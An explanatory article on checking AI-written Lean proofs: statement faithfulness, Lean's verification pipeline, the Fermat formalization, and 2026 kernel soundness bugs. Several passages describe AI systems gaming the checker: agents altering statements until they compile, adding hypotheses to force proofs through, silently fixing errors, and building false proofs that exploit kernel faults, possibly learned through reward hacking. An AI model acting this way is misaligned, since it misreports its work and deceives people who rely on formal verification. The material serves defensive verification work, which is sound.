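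For the fourth step, here are two tests of the definition of "even" from earlier, `∃ k : Nat, n = 2 * k`.

```
example : IsEven 4 := ⟨2, rfl⟩

example : ¬ IsEven 3 := by
  rintro ⟨k, hk⟩
  omega
```

The first test proves that 4 is even, and the second proves that 3 is not. The broken definition, `n = k`, makes every number even, so it would pass a test that 4 is even but fail the test with 3. Non-examples are easy to forget, but they catch definitions that cover too much. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of formal problem statements, run by Google DeepMind, in which over a third of the 7,559 entries are tests and basic facts of this sort.

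One could check the definition of a sporadic group by proving that the group is simple and has the right number of elements. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, has done this for constructions separate from Tau Ceti's, covering 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and several of the infinite families. Size doesn't always identify a simple group, because two of the infinite families contain different groups of equal size. Höhn tells these apart by counting conjugacy classes of elements of order two. A stronger test of Tau Ceti's definitions would prove that its groups are isomorphic to Höhn's, meaning the same up to relabelling. The other 11 sporadic groups, including the largest, the Monster, would have to be compared with another source.

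In the fifth step, if both versions of the statement have already been proved, a Lean proof that they are equivalent doesn't show that they mean the same thing, because any two true statements imply each other. The irrationality of √2 is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem in this sense. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this problem by working with unproved statements and requiring each proof of an implication to use the statement it started from. For a theorem that already has a proof, comparing definitions is more informative. For instance, one can prove that for every n, `IsEven n` holds exactly when n leaves remainder 0 on division by 2. The broken definition fails this comparison at n = 1.

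The best separate version of the statement is one that people wrote before the proof existed. OpenAI took the statement for its Navier–Stokes proof from *Formal Conjectures* and changed only things like imports and notation. A formal proof of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomial maps, also used a statement already in the collection. With a trusted statement in a separate file, a tool called comparator can confirm that the proof proves that statement. An older statement may still contain errors. The one for Erdős Problem 124 had an unintended extra hypothesis, but the AI system that solved the problem happened not to use it.

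Checking the formal statement is easier for famous conjectures, as Timothy Chow pointed out in the discussion that Rute opened. For an arbitrary lemma in a preprint, nobody will have written a formal statement in advance, and an ordinary referee will find it very hard to confirm that the Lean version matches. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model took eight days to formalize nearly the whole paper at its author's request. Two days later, a comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the formalized main theorem still depended on hypotheses that the paper did not make. Removing them took about another day.

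### How often AI-written statements are wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested how often Lean statements that compile are unfaithful to the original, using 227 statements from university textbooks. An AI agent built on GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, produced Lean statements that compiled for 87.2% of the 227, but only 57.7% of the 227 also passed two checks for faithfulness by AI judges. Human reviewers examined the 67 that compiled but failed the AI checks and confirmed that 54 were unfaithful, which is 27% of all the statements that compiled.

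Part of the cause was the agent's access to Lean's error messages. Without tools, the model produced 54 statements that compiled, and the judges rejected 9 of them. When it was given Lean's errors and could try again, 203 compiled, but the judges rejected 76. The model revised its statements until they compiled, and some revisions changed the meaning.

Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working without tools, produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the same statements. An AI judge rejected 54 of their translations, but two AI systems reviewed those 54 more closely and counted only 4 as real errors. The true number may be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted. The task was also relatively easy, since textbook statements, unlike the classification, rarely need thousands of lines of new definitions.

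Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, found a way to catch some errors without a judge. If a problem has only one answer, but Lean accepts proofs of two different answers to the formal version, the formal version is wrong. One problem was to find how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The formal version required only that the answer divide 12, so both 3 and 6 were provable. The test flagged 1.8% of the statements that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for school and competition problems, and at least 6.1% of those from smaller open models. These figures are lower bounds on the share of wrong statements, because the test can't catch a wrong statement that has only one provable answer.

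AI systems also tend to correct mistakes without mentioning it. In *LeanSide* (2026), a study of a system that checks students' proofs, experts judged that the system had unfaithfully formalized 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In those 22 steps, the student had typically made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, which the system had to fix before Lean would accept the statement.

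Experts writing by hand make mistakes too. Browning's team spent ten months on its 50 statements and reviewed each one in depth. Several rounds of AI auditing then found errors in 11 of them, which the team fixed before publication. By 2 October 2026, contributors to *Formal Conjectures* had merged 511 corrections of misformalizations into the collection, which Browning and colleagues put at 3,604 statements. One reading by an expert is therefore not enough. Reading and AI auditing catch different mistakes, so important statements should get both. *Formal Papers*, Google DeepMind's own collection of AI-formalized papers, carries a notice that people still need to verify whether the statements are faithful.

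### When a proof is evidence for its statement

Buzzard says that by far the strongest evidence that Tau Ceti states the classification correctly is that Axiom's code proves it. If the definition of one sporadic group mistakenly described some other group, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list, and the theorem that every finite simple group is on the list would be false. Axiom's agents were following a human proof that mathematicians had long accepted, and they would have got stuck at that group.

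The argument covers only mistakes that make the theorem false. If a definition were so loose that every finite simple group satisfied it, the theorem would be trivial and the proof would still go through. Similarly, if the list included a group that wasn't simple, the claim that the list is complete could still be true. Catching such mistakes requires testing the definitions directly, for example by proving that every group on the list is simple.

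A proof is also stronger evidence that a formal statement is faithful when a faithful statement was likely to be provable. As an illustration, suppose that of 1,000 formal statements, 900 are faithful, 80 contain a mistake that makes them false, and 20 contain a mistake that makes them trivial. If the original statements are all known theorems and a strong AI system proves everything that is provable, it will prove the 900 faithful statements and the 20 trivial ones. About 98% of the proved statements are then faithful, compared with 90% of the original 1,000.

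Now suppose the originals are open conjectures, and the system can prove only 1% of the faithful ones. It will prove 9 faithful statements and 20 trivial ones, so only 31% of the proved statements are faithful. A successful proof of an open problem can thus be a reason to recheck the statement. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run AI provers on the whole collection, and when they inspect the proofs and disproofs, they mostly find misformalizations.

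A proof is even weaker evidence if the same system wrote the statement and could change it while working on the proof. When the system can't finish a proof, the easiest fix is often to add the missing fact as a hypothesis. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes a library of AI-assisted formalizations in economics and computer science, reports that the most common problem its developers find is errors in statements, including theorems that assume facts they should prove.

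One precaution is to ask an AI system to look for a short proof or a disproof of the formal statement, as Browning and colleagues did in their audits. If a deep theorem has a ten-line proof, it has almost certainly been formalized incorrectly. A second precaution is to settle the statement before anyone starts on the proof, as happened with Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. In December 2025, eleven months before Alpöge released the proof, Elliot Glazer remarked in the forum discussion that people had thoroughly scrutinized that statement.

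## Running the checks on a large AI-written proof

Once people have settled on a formal statement, they still have to check whether the code proves it. In his November 2026 post on Xena, Buzzard gives four questions to ask about a Lean project, particularly an AI-generated one: whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel.

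Lean's developers recommend a sequence of checks that answers the last three questions. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes each check and what it leaves open.

### Why unreviewed AI proofs count as malicious

The developers call a proof honest if its author was trying to write a valid one. Honest code may contain bugs, but nothing in it is there only to get around Lean's checks. They call code malicious if it is deliberately written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or damage the computer, and they classify every unreviewed AI-written proof as malicious.

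The checks have to allow for anything the code might contain, because nobody can read through millions of lines. In a short file, a person can quickly see that there is only ordinary mathematics. An AI system that has to produce an accepted proof keeps trying until Lean accepts something, and exploiting a loophole would end the search just as well as finding a proof. The checks are a precaution and don't imply that AI systems usually cheat.

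The worry that an AI agent will exploit bugs in Lean is so far mostly theoretical. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not yet seen one try this unless someone explicitly asked it to. But current models could do it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding a kernel bug in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Treating an honest proof as malicious takes only some extra computer time.

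### The sequence of checks

| Check | What it catches | What it still trusts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the project in a sandbox and read the messages | Errors, unfinished proofs, faulty tactics | All imported code, and Lean's own records | Hours on a large machine for the longest proofs |
| List the theorem's axioms | A `sorry` anywhere the theorem depends on, added axioms, compiled code | That no code has tampered with Lean's records or the statement | One command after the build |
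| Replay the stored proofs | Theorems that entered Lean's records without passing the kernel | That the stored files are well formed and the statement means what it seems to | Another run of the kernel |
| Run comparator with an independent checker | Altered statements, deliberately malicious code, bugs that only one checker has | The trusted statement, the sandbox, comparator itself and Lean's logic | Another build, an export, and a run of each checker |

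The command `lake build` compiles a Lean project. If it finishes without errors or warnings, Lean has translated every statement and the kernel has accepted a proof of each one. Compiling also runs the author's code, so an unreviewed project should be compiled in a sandbox, an environment that keeps a program from reaching the rest of the computer. Lean's developers warn that once malicious code has taken over a machine, no later check on that machine can be trusted.

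A theorem can pass this check and still depend on a gap somewhere else. Here is a small example.

```
theorem bad_step (n : Nat) : n < n := by
  sorry

theorem main_result : 0 < 0 :=
  bad_step 0

#print axioms main_result
```

Lean gives a warning at `bad_step`, but it accepts `main_result` without one, although 0 is not less than 0. In a project with tens of thousands of files, someone could easily miss the warning. The last line prints the axioms that `main_result` depends on, directly or through other theorems. Here it prints `sorryAx`, the axiom that stands in for missing proofs. For an ordinary complete proof, the list contains only `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, Lean's three standard axioms.

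It's important to check which axioms the theorem itself uses. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the AI agents that write a website applied Buzzard's four questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. The agents used a newer command, `lake check`, which also reports axioms but covers everything it examines, including Lean's basic library. So it printed all three standard axioms even for a project whose only theorem used none.

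### Axioms from compiled code

If another name appears on the list, the author may have declared an extra axiom, or the proof may rely on compiled code. Lean has no proof of a compiled calculation's result, so it records the result as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without checking. Up to version 4.28, a single axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, covered all these calculations. Since version 4.29, Lean has added a separate axiom for each calculation.

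The compiled program might not match the definition. Lean lets a library attach a fast version to a function, and Lean doesn't check that the two agree. Suppose someone defines a correct test for prime numbers but attaches a fast version that always returns true. A proof that runs the compiled code could then conclude that 4 is prime, even though evaluating the definition in the kernel would return false.

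Lean's developers consider compiled code generally trustworthy inside well-known tactics such as `bv_decide`, because that code is fixed and people have vetted it. There is no such assurance for an unreviewed AI proof. Comparator and the replay tool can't check proofs that rely on compiled code, because they have no access to the compiler, so an author who wants to run all the checks has to avoid compiled code.

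### Replaying the proofs and comparing the statement

When Lean builds a project, it stores the definitions, statements and proof terms in files. A tool called lean4checker reads these files and checks their contents with the kernel again. This catches theorems that code added to Lean's records without a kernel check. It also catches rare mistakes in how Lean keeps those records, for instance when it processes many proofs at once. To save time, a user can tell the tool to assume that a trusted library such as Mathlib is correct.

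However, lean4checker assumes that the stored files have a valid format, and an attacker could craft a malformed one. It also has no trusted copy of the theorem to compare with, so an author who has changed what `+` means can pass the replay with a valid proof of a different theorem.

Comparator deals with both problems. The user first writes the statement in a separate file, called the challenge, with `sorry` in place of the proof. For the theorem about even numbers, the file would look like this.

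```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k : Nat, n = 2 * k

theorem isEven_add (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports the proof terms. Outside the sandbox, where the submitted code cannot interfere, it checks the export's format, compares the statement with the challenge, and replays the proofs. If the submission defined `IsEven` by `n = k`, comparator would reject it because the theorem would no longer match the challenge. For a theorem such as the classification of finite simple groups, the challenge also needs the thousands of lines that define the groups, or a library that the user trusts to define them.

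The user also lists the permitted axioms in a settings file and chooses whether to run nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. In the sample settings on Reservoir, Lean's package index, nanoda is switched off. A report that a proof "passed comparator" may therefore mean that only the official kernel checked it. Switching nanoda on addresses Buzzard's question about kernel bugs much better, because a false proof would then pass only if two separately written programs both accepted it.

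It is unlikely but possible for two checkers to accept the same false proof. In July 2026, a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda by using a different bug in each. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) therefore advises users to keep both programs up to date.

Since October, people have been able to run more checkers with one command, `lake check`. It exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs four other checkers and a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory. Comparator is still the tool for comparing the result with a trusted statement, and the *Lean Language Reference* recommends always using it when a proof might be malicious.

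### Fermat's Last Theorem in 29,511 pieces

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem went through these checks and one more that was needed because of how it was built. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the successful run began on 7 August 2026 and took 11 days. Dozens of Claude agents worked in parallel on the 13 million lines. People sometimes commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

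Anthropic reports that in earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The team then switched to Prove2Me, a platform from a group at Columbia University. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) describes how the platform breaks a large theorem into small tasks and keeps a graph of which results depend on which.

Each task on Prove2Me is a card with one theorem statement and, once an agent has supplied it, a proof. To check a card, the platform compiles its proof together with the statements of the theorems it uses, but replaces their proofs with the placeholder `sorry`. The platform can therefore check a card without recompiling all the proofs it depends on, and an agent can use a theorem that nobody has proved yet. At 10 p.m. Eastern time on 17 August, an agent proved the last open card, and Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. The finished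 proof used 29,511 theorems.

Even if every card has a proof, the whole result may still be unproved. Let A be the statement that 1 = 2, and let B be the statement that 2 = 3.

```
theorem a_from_b (h : 2 = 3) : 1 = 2 := by omega

theorem b_from_a (h : 1 = 2) : 2 = 3 := by omega
```

Let A be the statement 1 = 2 and B the statement 2 = 3. Lean accepts a proof that B implies A and a proof that A implies B. Both proofs are correct, because subtracting 1 from each side of 2 = 3 gives 1 = 2, and adding 1 to each side of 1 = 2 gives 2 = 3. Now suppose that a platform has one card for A and one for B. It checks the proof of A while assuming B, and the proof of B while assuming A. Both proofs pass, so the platform marks A and B as proved, although both are false and the proofs show only that each implies the other.

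In a large project, a circular argument could run through dozens of theorems without any individual proof looking wrong. Prove2Me's graph is supposed to contain no circles, but the platform maintains that graph and Lean's kernel doesn't check it. Valid steps can't lead from true statements to a false one, but false statements in a circle can support each other. The agents did write some false statements during the run. Other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. On the last day, a false lemma passed one review before another agent computed a case and found a counterexample.

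A proof can be checked in parts as long as the parts don't depend on each other in a circle. In *Checking large AI generated projects*, a forum discussion that Rute (2025) opened, Carneiro explained how this works for the modules (files) of an ordinary Lean project. If everything a module imports is correct, a successful check shows that the module is correct too. Because Lean doesn't allow circular imports, people can check modules in any order, or all at once, and combine the results, as long as every import gets checked. Rute mentioned that SafeVerify, an earlier tool for comparing proofs with trusted statements, trusted a file's imports without rechecking them. Someone could have hidden a bad proof in an imported file and used it in a clean one.

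### Rechecking the whole proof

Twenty-five minutes after the platform marked the theorem as proved, a person on the team asked in the team chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized. A Claude agent recommended describing it as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The agent said the re-check had to confirm that every proof compiled from source outside the platform, matched the statement on its card, and used only the three standard axioms and the theorems listed on the card. It also had to confirm that the dependency graph had no cycles.

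The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 cards from source. A day later they built everything as a single Lean project. In a single project, Lean has to record a theorem before another proof can use it, so a circular dependency would have stopped the build. If the proofs of A and B had each relied on the other theorem, Lean would have reached one proof before the theorem it needed had been recorded.

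The team set up the build to fail unless the final theorem depended on exactly the three standard axioms. This also ensured that real proofs had replaced every `sorry` on the platform, since any `sorry` left among the theorems used would have added `sorryAx` to the list of axioms.

The same build derived Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from Claude's result. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces the statement Claude proved, which requires a, b and c to be positive and so avoids the counterexamples with zero. Asher also used AI agents to compare parts of the proof with the published papers, and found that some intermediate results cover only the special curves the argument needs. This would matter to anyone citing those results, but it can't weaken the final theorem, because its statement uses only Mathlib's definitions.

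Finally, the team ran two outside tools on the released files. Comparator confirmed that the theorem matched a reference file that imported only Mathlib, found no other axioms, and replayed the whole proof through the official kernel. Nanoda, which the team had patched to run faster, then accepted every declaration. Anthropic describes the patches as small and says they leave the typing rules unchanged. The patches are public and worth an outside review, because a change meant to save time can accidentally skip a necessary check. But the official kernel had already accepted the same proof, so a mistake in the patches alone could not have let a false theorem through.

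*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the result on 4 September. That was 18 days after the platform had marked the theorem as proved.

### Who can repeat the check

A clean build of the Fermat proof takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory. That is about 563 core-hours, so an eight-core computer with enough memory would need around three days, but an ordinary laptop has far too little memory.

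When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code, he put it in a sandbox on his own machine and started to compile it, but the machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the build succeeded.

His build was an outside check, but it ran on a machine that Anthropic, the proof's producer, had provided. There is no sign that this affected the result, but a determined sceptic would want to repeat the build on hardware that Anthropic doesn't control. A university with a computing cluster could do this, or anyone willing to rent a large server for a day.

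Longer proofs will be harder to recheck. If build time grew in proportion to length, Axiom's proof of the classification would take about 19 hours to build on the same machine. De Moura reports that people in the Lean community are writing proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines. At that rate, building one would take about 18 days. He writes that the current method of running external checkers doesn't scale to libraries of this size. His team is working on a more compact export format and on incremental checking, which wouldn't have to start from the beginning each time. The current method can still be used on some very large proofs, though. Anthropic successfully checked the Fermat proof with nanoda, and people checking the 17-million-line Riemann proof used con-leche, one of the checkers that now come with Lean.

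It would help if authors published their exported proof terms along with the source code. Someone who has the terms can skip the build, which takes most of the computing, and doesn't need to run any of the author's code. According to de Moura, con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads. At the same rate per line, it would check the Fermat proof in about nine minutes. The actual time could be quite different, and the check might still need a lot of memory, but many more people could probably run it than a six-hour build on 96 cores. They would still have to confirm that the exported theorem matched a trusted statement.

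Most readers won't run any of these checks. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims people have verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't consider himself to know such a result until he has studied it and convinced himself.

Friedman is right that a reader who can't repeat a check has to trust someone, but the trust required is fairly narrow. A referee who approves a paper is reporting a judgement that another referee may not share, whereas someone who reports a Lean check is claiming that certain programs accepted certain files. Anyone with the same programs, the same files and a large enough machine can test that claim, so a false report would be easy to expose, provided somebody tries. Buzzard repeated the build of the Fermat proof, so readers don't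 depend on Anthropic alone for the claim that the code compiles. A reader who knows of no outside repetition of the comparator and nanoda runs is relying on Anthropic's account of them.

Others can repeat a check only if the report identifies the exact version of the code, the Lean release, the commands, and the version of each checker with any patches. Artificial Wasteland found that these details matter even for small files. With Lean 4.36.0, two of its 26 files no longer compiled, and eight theorems in the others listed `Classical.choice` as an extra axiom, although nobody had edited the files. The theorems still meant the same thing, but Lean now used a different library proof that relied on that axiom. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions had specified a Lean release.

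A reader without a large machine can still do part of the checking. The reference file for Fermat's Last Theorem imports only Mathlib, so a laptop can compile it quickly, and the reader can then see which statement comparator matched against the proof.

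## Errors in the checker itself

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement, such as Lean's proposition `False`, which should have no proof. Anything follows from a contradiction, so someone who can get the kernel to accept a proof of `False` can also get it to accept a "proof" of the Riemann hypothesis or of its negation. Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers fixed eight soundness bugs in the kernel and the software around it. AI models helped find at least five of them.

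### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing has found no counterexample, as Paulson notes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026).

On 25 July Ramana Kumar, working with AI, published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture with no `sorry` in it. Both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post about a bet on flawed proofs, Kumar cheekily used it to help launch a company, and anyone who reviewed the code, including Claude, could tell it was cheating.

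On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the repository to a short proof of `False` and reported it. De Moura writes that the developers pushed a fix one hour later, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day.

The fault was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type is nested if it mentions itself inside another type, as here:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node (children : List Tree) : Tree
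```

Lean allows nested definitions, such as defining a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees. To check one, the kernel first rewrites it without the nesting. For certain unusual definitions, the rewriting dropped part of the original, so the kernel never checked that part. Ordinary Lean code can't trigger the fault, because the elaborator checks the same part earlier. De Moura classifies it as a programming mistake, not a hole in Lean's theory.

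Nanoda did check the missing part, but the week-old copy had an unrelated fault that let the false proof through. Jeremy Chen had already reported that fault, and the current version no longer had it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had read the report about nanoda. Breitner hypothesizes that models had recently become strong enough to find such faults.

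Comparator didn't protect users who ran it with the official kernel alone, according to the 4.32.2 notes from Lean (2026).

### The other faults of 2026

| Lean release | Kind of fault | Finder | What stopped false proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Missing check on the variables in some definitions | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Missing check on nested inductive types | Ramana Kumar, with AI; Kiran Gopinathan reported it | An up-to-date nanoda |
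| 4.33.0, 10 August | Three further faults, one of them in the module system | Not named in the release notes | Comparator for two; an outside checker such as nanoda for the third |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Comparisons whose result depended on earlier ones | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Nanoda |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition | Selsam, with internal models | Probably Lean4Lean, but not nanoda |
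| 4.33.1, 21 August | Memory corruption when a counter overflowed | Selsam, with internal models | Checkers that don't run on Lean's own runtime |

The July fault that Hulin found was the least serious. According to the Lean Language Reference, only malicious code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The 4.33.0 notes from Lean (2026) list 12 changes to the kernel, including fixes for both July faults. Several of these changes add checks where nobody had found a soundness bug.

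The comparison fault came from the kernel's record of expressions it had found equal. If the kernel had found that a equals b and that b equals c, it also treated a and c as equal. That is mathematically correct, but the kernel's comparison is incomplete, so comparing a and c directly might not have shown that they were equal. The result of a comparison could therefore change during a run, although other parts of the kernel relied on it staying the same. The developers replaced the record with one that stores only the pairs the kernel has actually compared.

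The memory fault was in Lean's runtime, the code that supports every running Lean program, and did not involve logic. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory, and someone could make that counter overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The 4.33.1 notes from Lean (2026) also mention bugs in GMP, the library that the kernel uses for arithmetic on large numbers. The official Linux builds had used an old version of GMP that could give wrong results in rare cases. Lean now requires a newer version and by default limits how large a number the kernel will compute.

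Version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, also includes all three of Selsam's fixes and adds further safeguards. De Moura's October post on version 4.35.0 describes more work to strengthen the kernel.

Other proof assistants have had similar trouble. Rocq, an older system based on much the same kind of logic, has a kernel component called the guard checker, which makes sure that recursive definitions come to an end. Without such a safeguard, a proof could simply refer to itself:

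```
theorem loop (n : Nat) : n < n := loop n
```

Lean rejects a recursive argument that never reaches a starting case. Its elaborator must translate recursion into a restricted form before the kernel will accept it, whereas Rocq's kernel checks the recursive definition directly, using a guard checker. The guard checker failed to detect endless recursion in some groups of functions that call each other. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* credits Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with finding the fault. Rocq's changelog credits Yann Leray with the fix in version 9.2.0, which Rocq's *All Releases* lists under 27 March. Version 9.1, released six months earlier, had fixed three other inconsistencies in the guard checker.

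Another Rocq fault involved universes, the levels that stop a type from containing itself. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026), the Fedora Linux project opened a ticket for the fault on 24 August and closed it on 6 October with packages of version 9.3.0.

### What a second checker adds

If two checkers disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a fault or a limitation. Slides from Lean (2026) give this as the main argument for having several kernels, since a disagreement exposes bugs that neither kernel would reveal alone. The argument works only if the kernels make different mistakes.

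Paulson doubts that second checkers are worth the resources they require. He compares storing proof terms for another program to check with towing a spare car everywhere and finding that it won't start when the first car breaks down. When he wrote this on 30 July, he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

Three weeks later, the notes for 4.33.1 described a near-counterexample. An OpenAI agent had built two false proofs that exploited the comparison fault, and nanoda rejects both. The fault was already known by then, so nanoda didn't discover it, but anyone who had run both checkers on such a proof a month earlier would have been warned by nanoda's rejection.

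Paulson also argues that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel, which makes bugs more likely. In HOL Light and its relatives, code outside the kernel constructs inductive types from a few simple rules, so a mistake in that code can't produce a false theorem. Several of the 2026 faults support his point. The Collatz fault and one of the others in 4.33.0 concerned nested inductive types, and the March fault in Rocq concerned nested recursive functions. Breitner has since written lean-inductive-models, a tool that takes steps towards translating Lean's inductive types into simpler forms and checking those. It catches both false proofs from the OpenAI agent.

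Two checkers can share a fault for several reasons, most obviously shared code. Carneiro based Lean4Lean's treatment of inductive types on the official kernel, so Lean4Lean had the Collatz fault too. Bailey wrote nanoda separately and in another programming language, but it had the same error as the official kernel in its test for whether an expression is a proposition.

The lack of a full specification may partly explain these errors. In January, when Breitner, Hanson and colleagues discussed the *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026), Breitner said that people writing checkers had little to go on besides the official kernel. A month later he was still asking whether an outside checker should reproduce all of that kernel's odd behaviour. Someone who learns the rules from the official kernel may also copy its mistakes. Shared tests help because they cover difficult cases that a checker's developer might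 not think of. By February, writing tests for the arena had exposed problems in both complete outside checkers.

Adding checkers doesn't help if the statement being proved is wrong. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstated version required only that the sum of two primes minus the even number equal 0. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 + 3 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 up. An online version of comparator ran six kernel checks, and all six correctly accepted the proof of the misstated version.

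### Checkers with a proof of correctness

Testing finds common errors, but Carneiro points out that soundness bugs usually lie in cases the developer never considered. Lean 3, the previous version of the system, never had a reported soundness bug in its kernel. For Lean 4, the developers added features to speed up the kernel, including fast arithmetic and direct support for nested inductive types, and these features introduced some bugs.

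Carneiro's response was Lean4Lean, a checker written in Lean so that its correctness can be proved in Lean as well. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. The proof has three layers:

- an exact definition of when an expression has a given type, with rules like the four in the `and_swap` example;
- theorems about those rules, for example that a proof stays valid if someone adds an assumption it doesn't use;
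- proofs that the checker's functions follow the rules.

The proof covers the core of the checker but not yet inductive types. Through this work, Carneiro found a soundness bug in the official kernel, which is now fixed. The Collatz fault was in the unfinished part, and de Moura expects that completing the proof would have revealed it.

Con-leche, one of the checkers people ran on the Riemann proof, has a proof that covers inductive types too. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. According to de Moura, the proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, the collection has a model in set theory, meaning a mathematical structure in which all the theorems hold. `False` holds in no structure, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. The argument assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent.

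The official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. This looks circular, because a fault in the kernel could in principle have made it accept a false claim of soundness. That would require con-leche's proof to trigger the fault, and people can look for this by running other checkers on the same proof. Like any other AI-written proof, it needs a careful reading of its statement and the full sequence of checks.

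The theorem is about con-leche's source code. Lean's compiler turns that code into a program, which relies on the same runtime that had the memory fault in August. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and then proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime is very unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so checking a proof with both programs gives good protection against such bugs.

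Candle is a verified version of HOL Light, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, which is simpler than Lean's logic. Its developers proved that every theorem Candle produces is valid in higher-order logic, and their proof extends to the machine code that runs on the processor. Candle can't check Lean proofs directly. Someone would first have to translate the definitions, the statement and the proof into higher-order logic, and then confirm that the translated statement means the same thing as the original.

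None of these proofs covers the hardware, but a random memory error is far more likely to crash the checker or make it reject a valid proof than to make it accept an invalid one. A contradiction in Lean's logic would be worse, because every correct checker would then accept false theorems. Carneiro's consistency result makes such a contradiction unlikely.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate search

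Years of ordinary use are good evidence that proofs written in good faith rarely run into a fault in the kernel, but much weaker evidence that the same is true of proofs from an AI system that is rewarded whenever the kernel accepts its output.

Suppose, for illustration, that the kernel has a fault that one wrong attempt in a million would trigger by chance. A person who makes 100 wrong attempts has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering it. For a system that makes ten million wrong attempts, the chance is

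1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.99995.

Training can make a fault in the checker a bigger problem. If a system gets a reward for a proof that passed only because of the fault, it becomes more likely to produce similar proofs, so it no longer hits the fault only by chance.

According to the 4.34.0 notes from Lean (2026), all three faults that Selsam reported require deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources but not to people who compile their own code. Max, who co-wrote the post about the bet, is unsure whether OpenAI was deliberately looking for all the faults it found or whether some came up because a model was cheating in training.

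Developers can use the same kind of search to find and fix faults before they let an invalid proof pass. Hulin and Selsam both used AI models to look for soundness bugs and reported what they found.

### How much acceptance should change one's mind

An accepted proof is strong evidence for a claim if accepted proofs of false claims are rare. Suppose an AI system has a 0.5 probability of producing an accepted proof if the claim is true, and a 0.001 probability of doing so if the claim is false, by finding a fault in the checker. Acceptance is then 500 times as likely if the claim is true, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 500. If the odds were even before the proof was accepted, they are 500 to 1 afterward.

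A claim with an accepted proof is much less likely to be true if it was improbable to begin with. If only 100 of 10,000 claims are true, the system produces accepted proofs of 50 of the true claims and of about 10 of the 9,900 false ones. The odds that a claim with an accepted proof is true are then only about 5 to 1.

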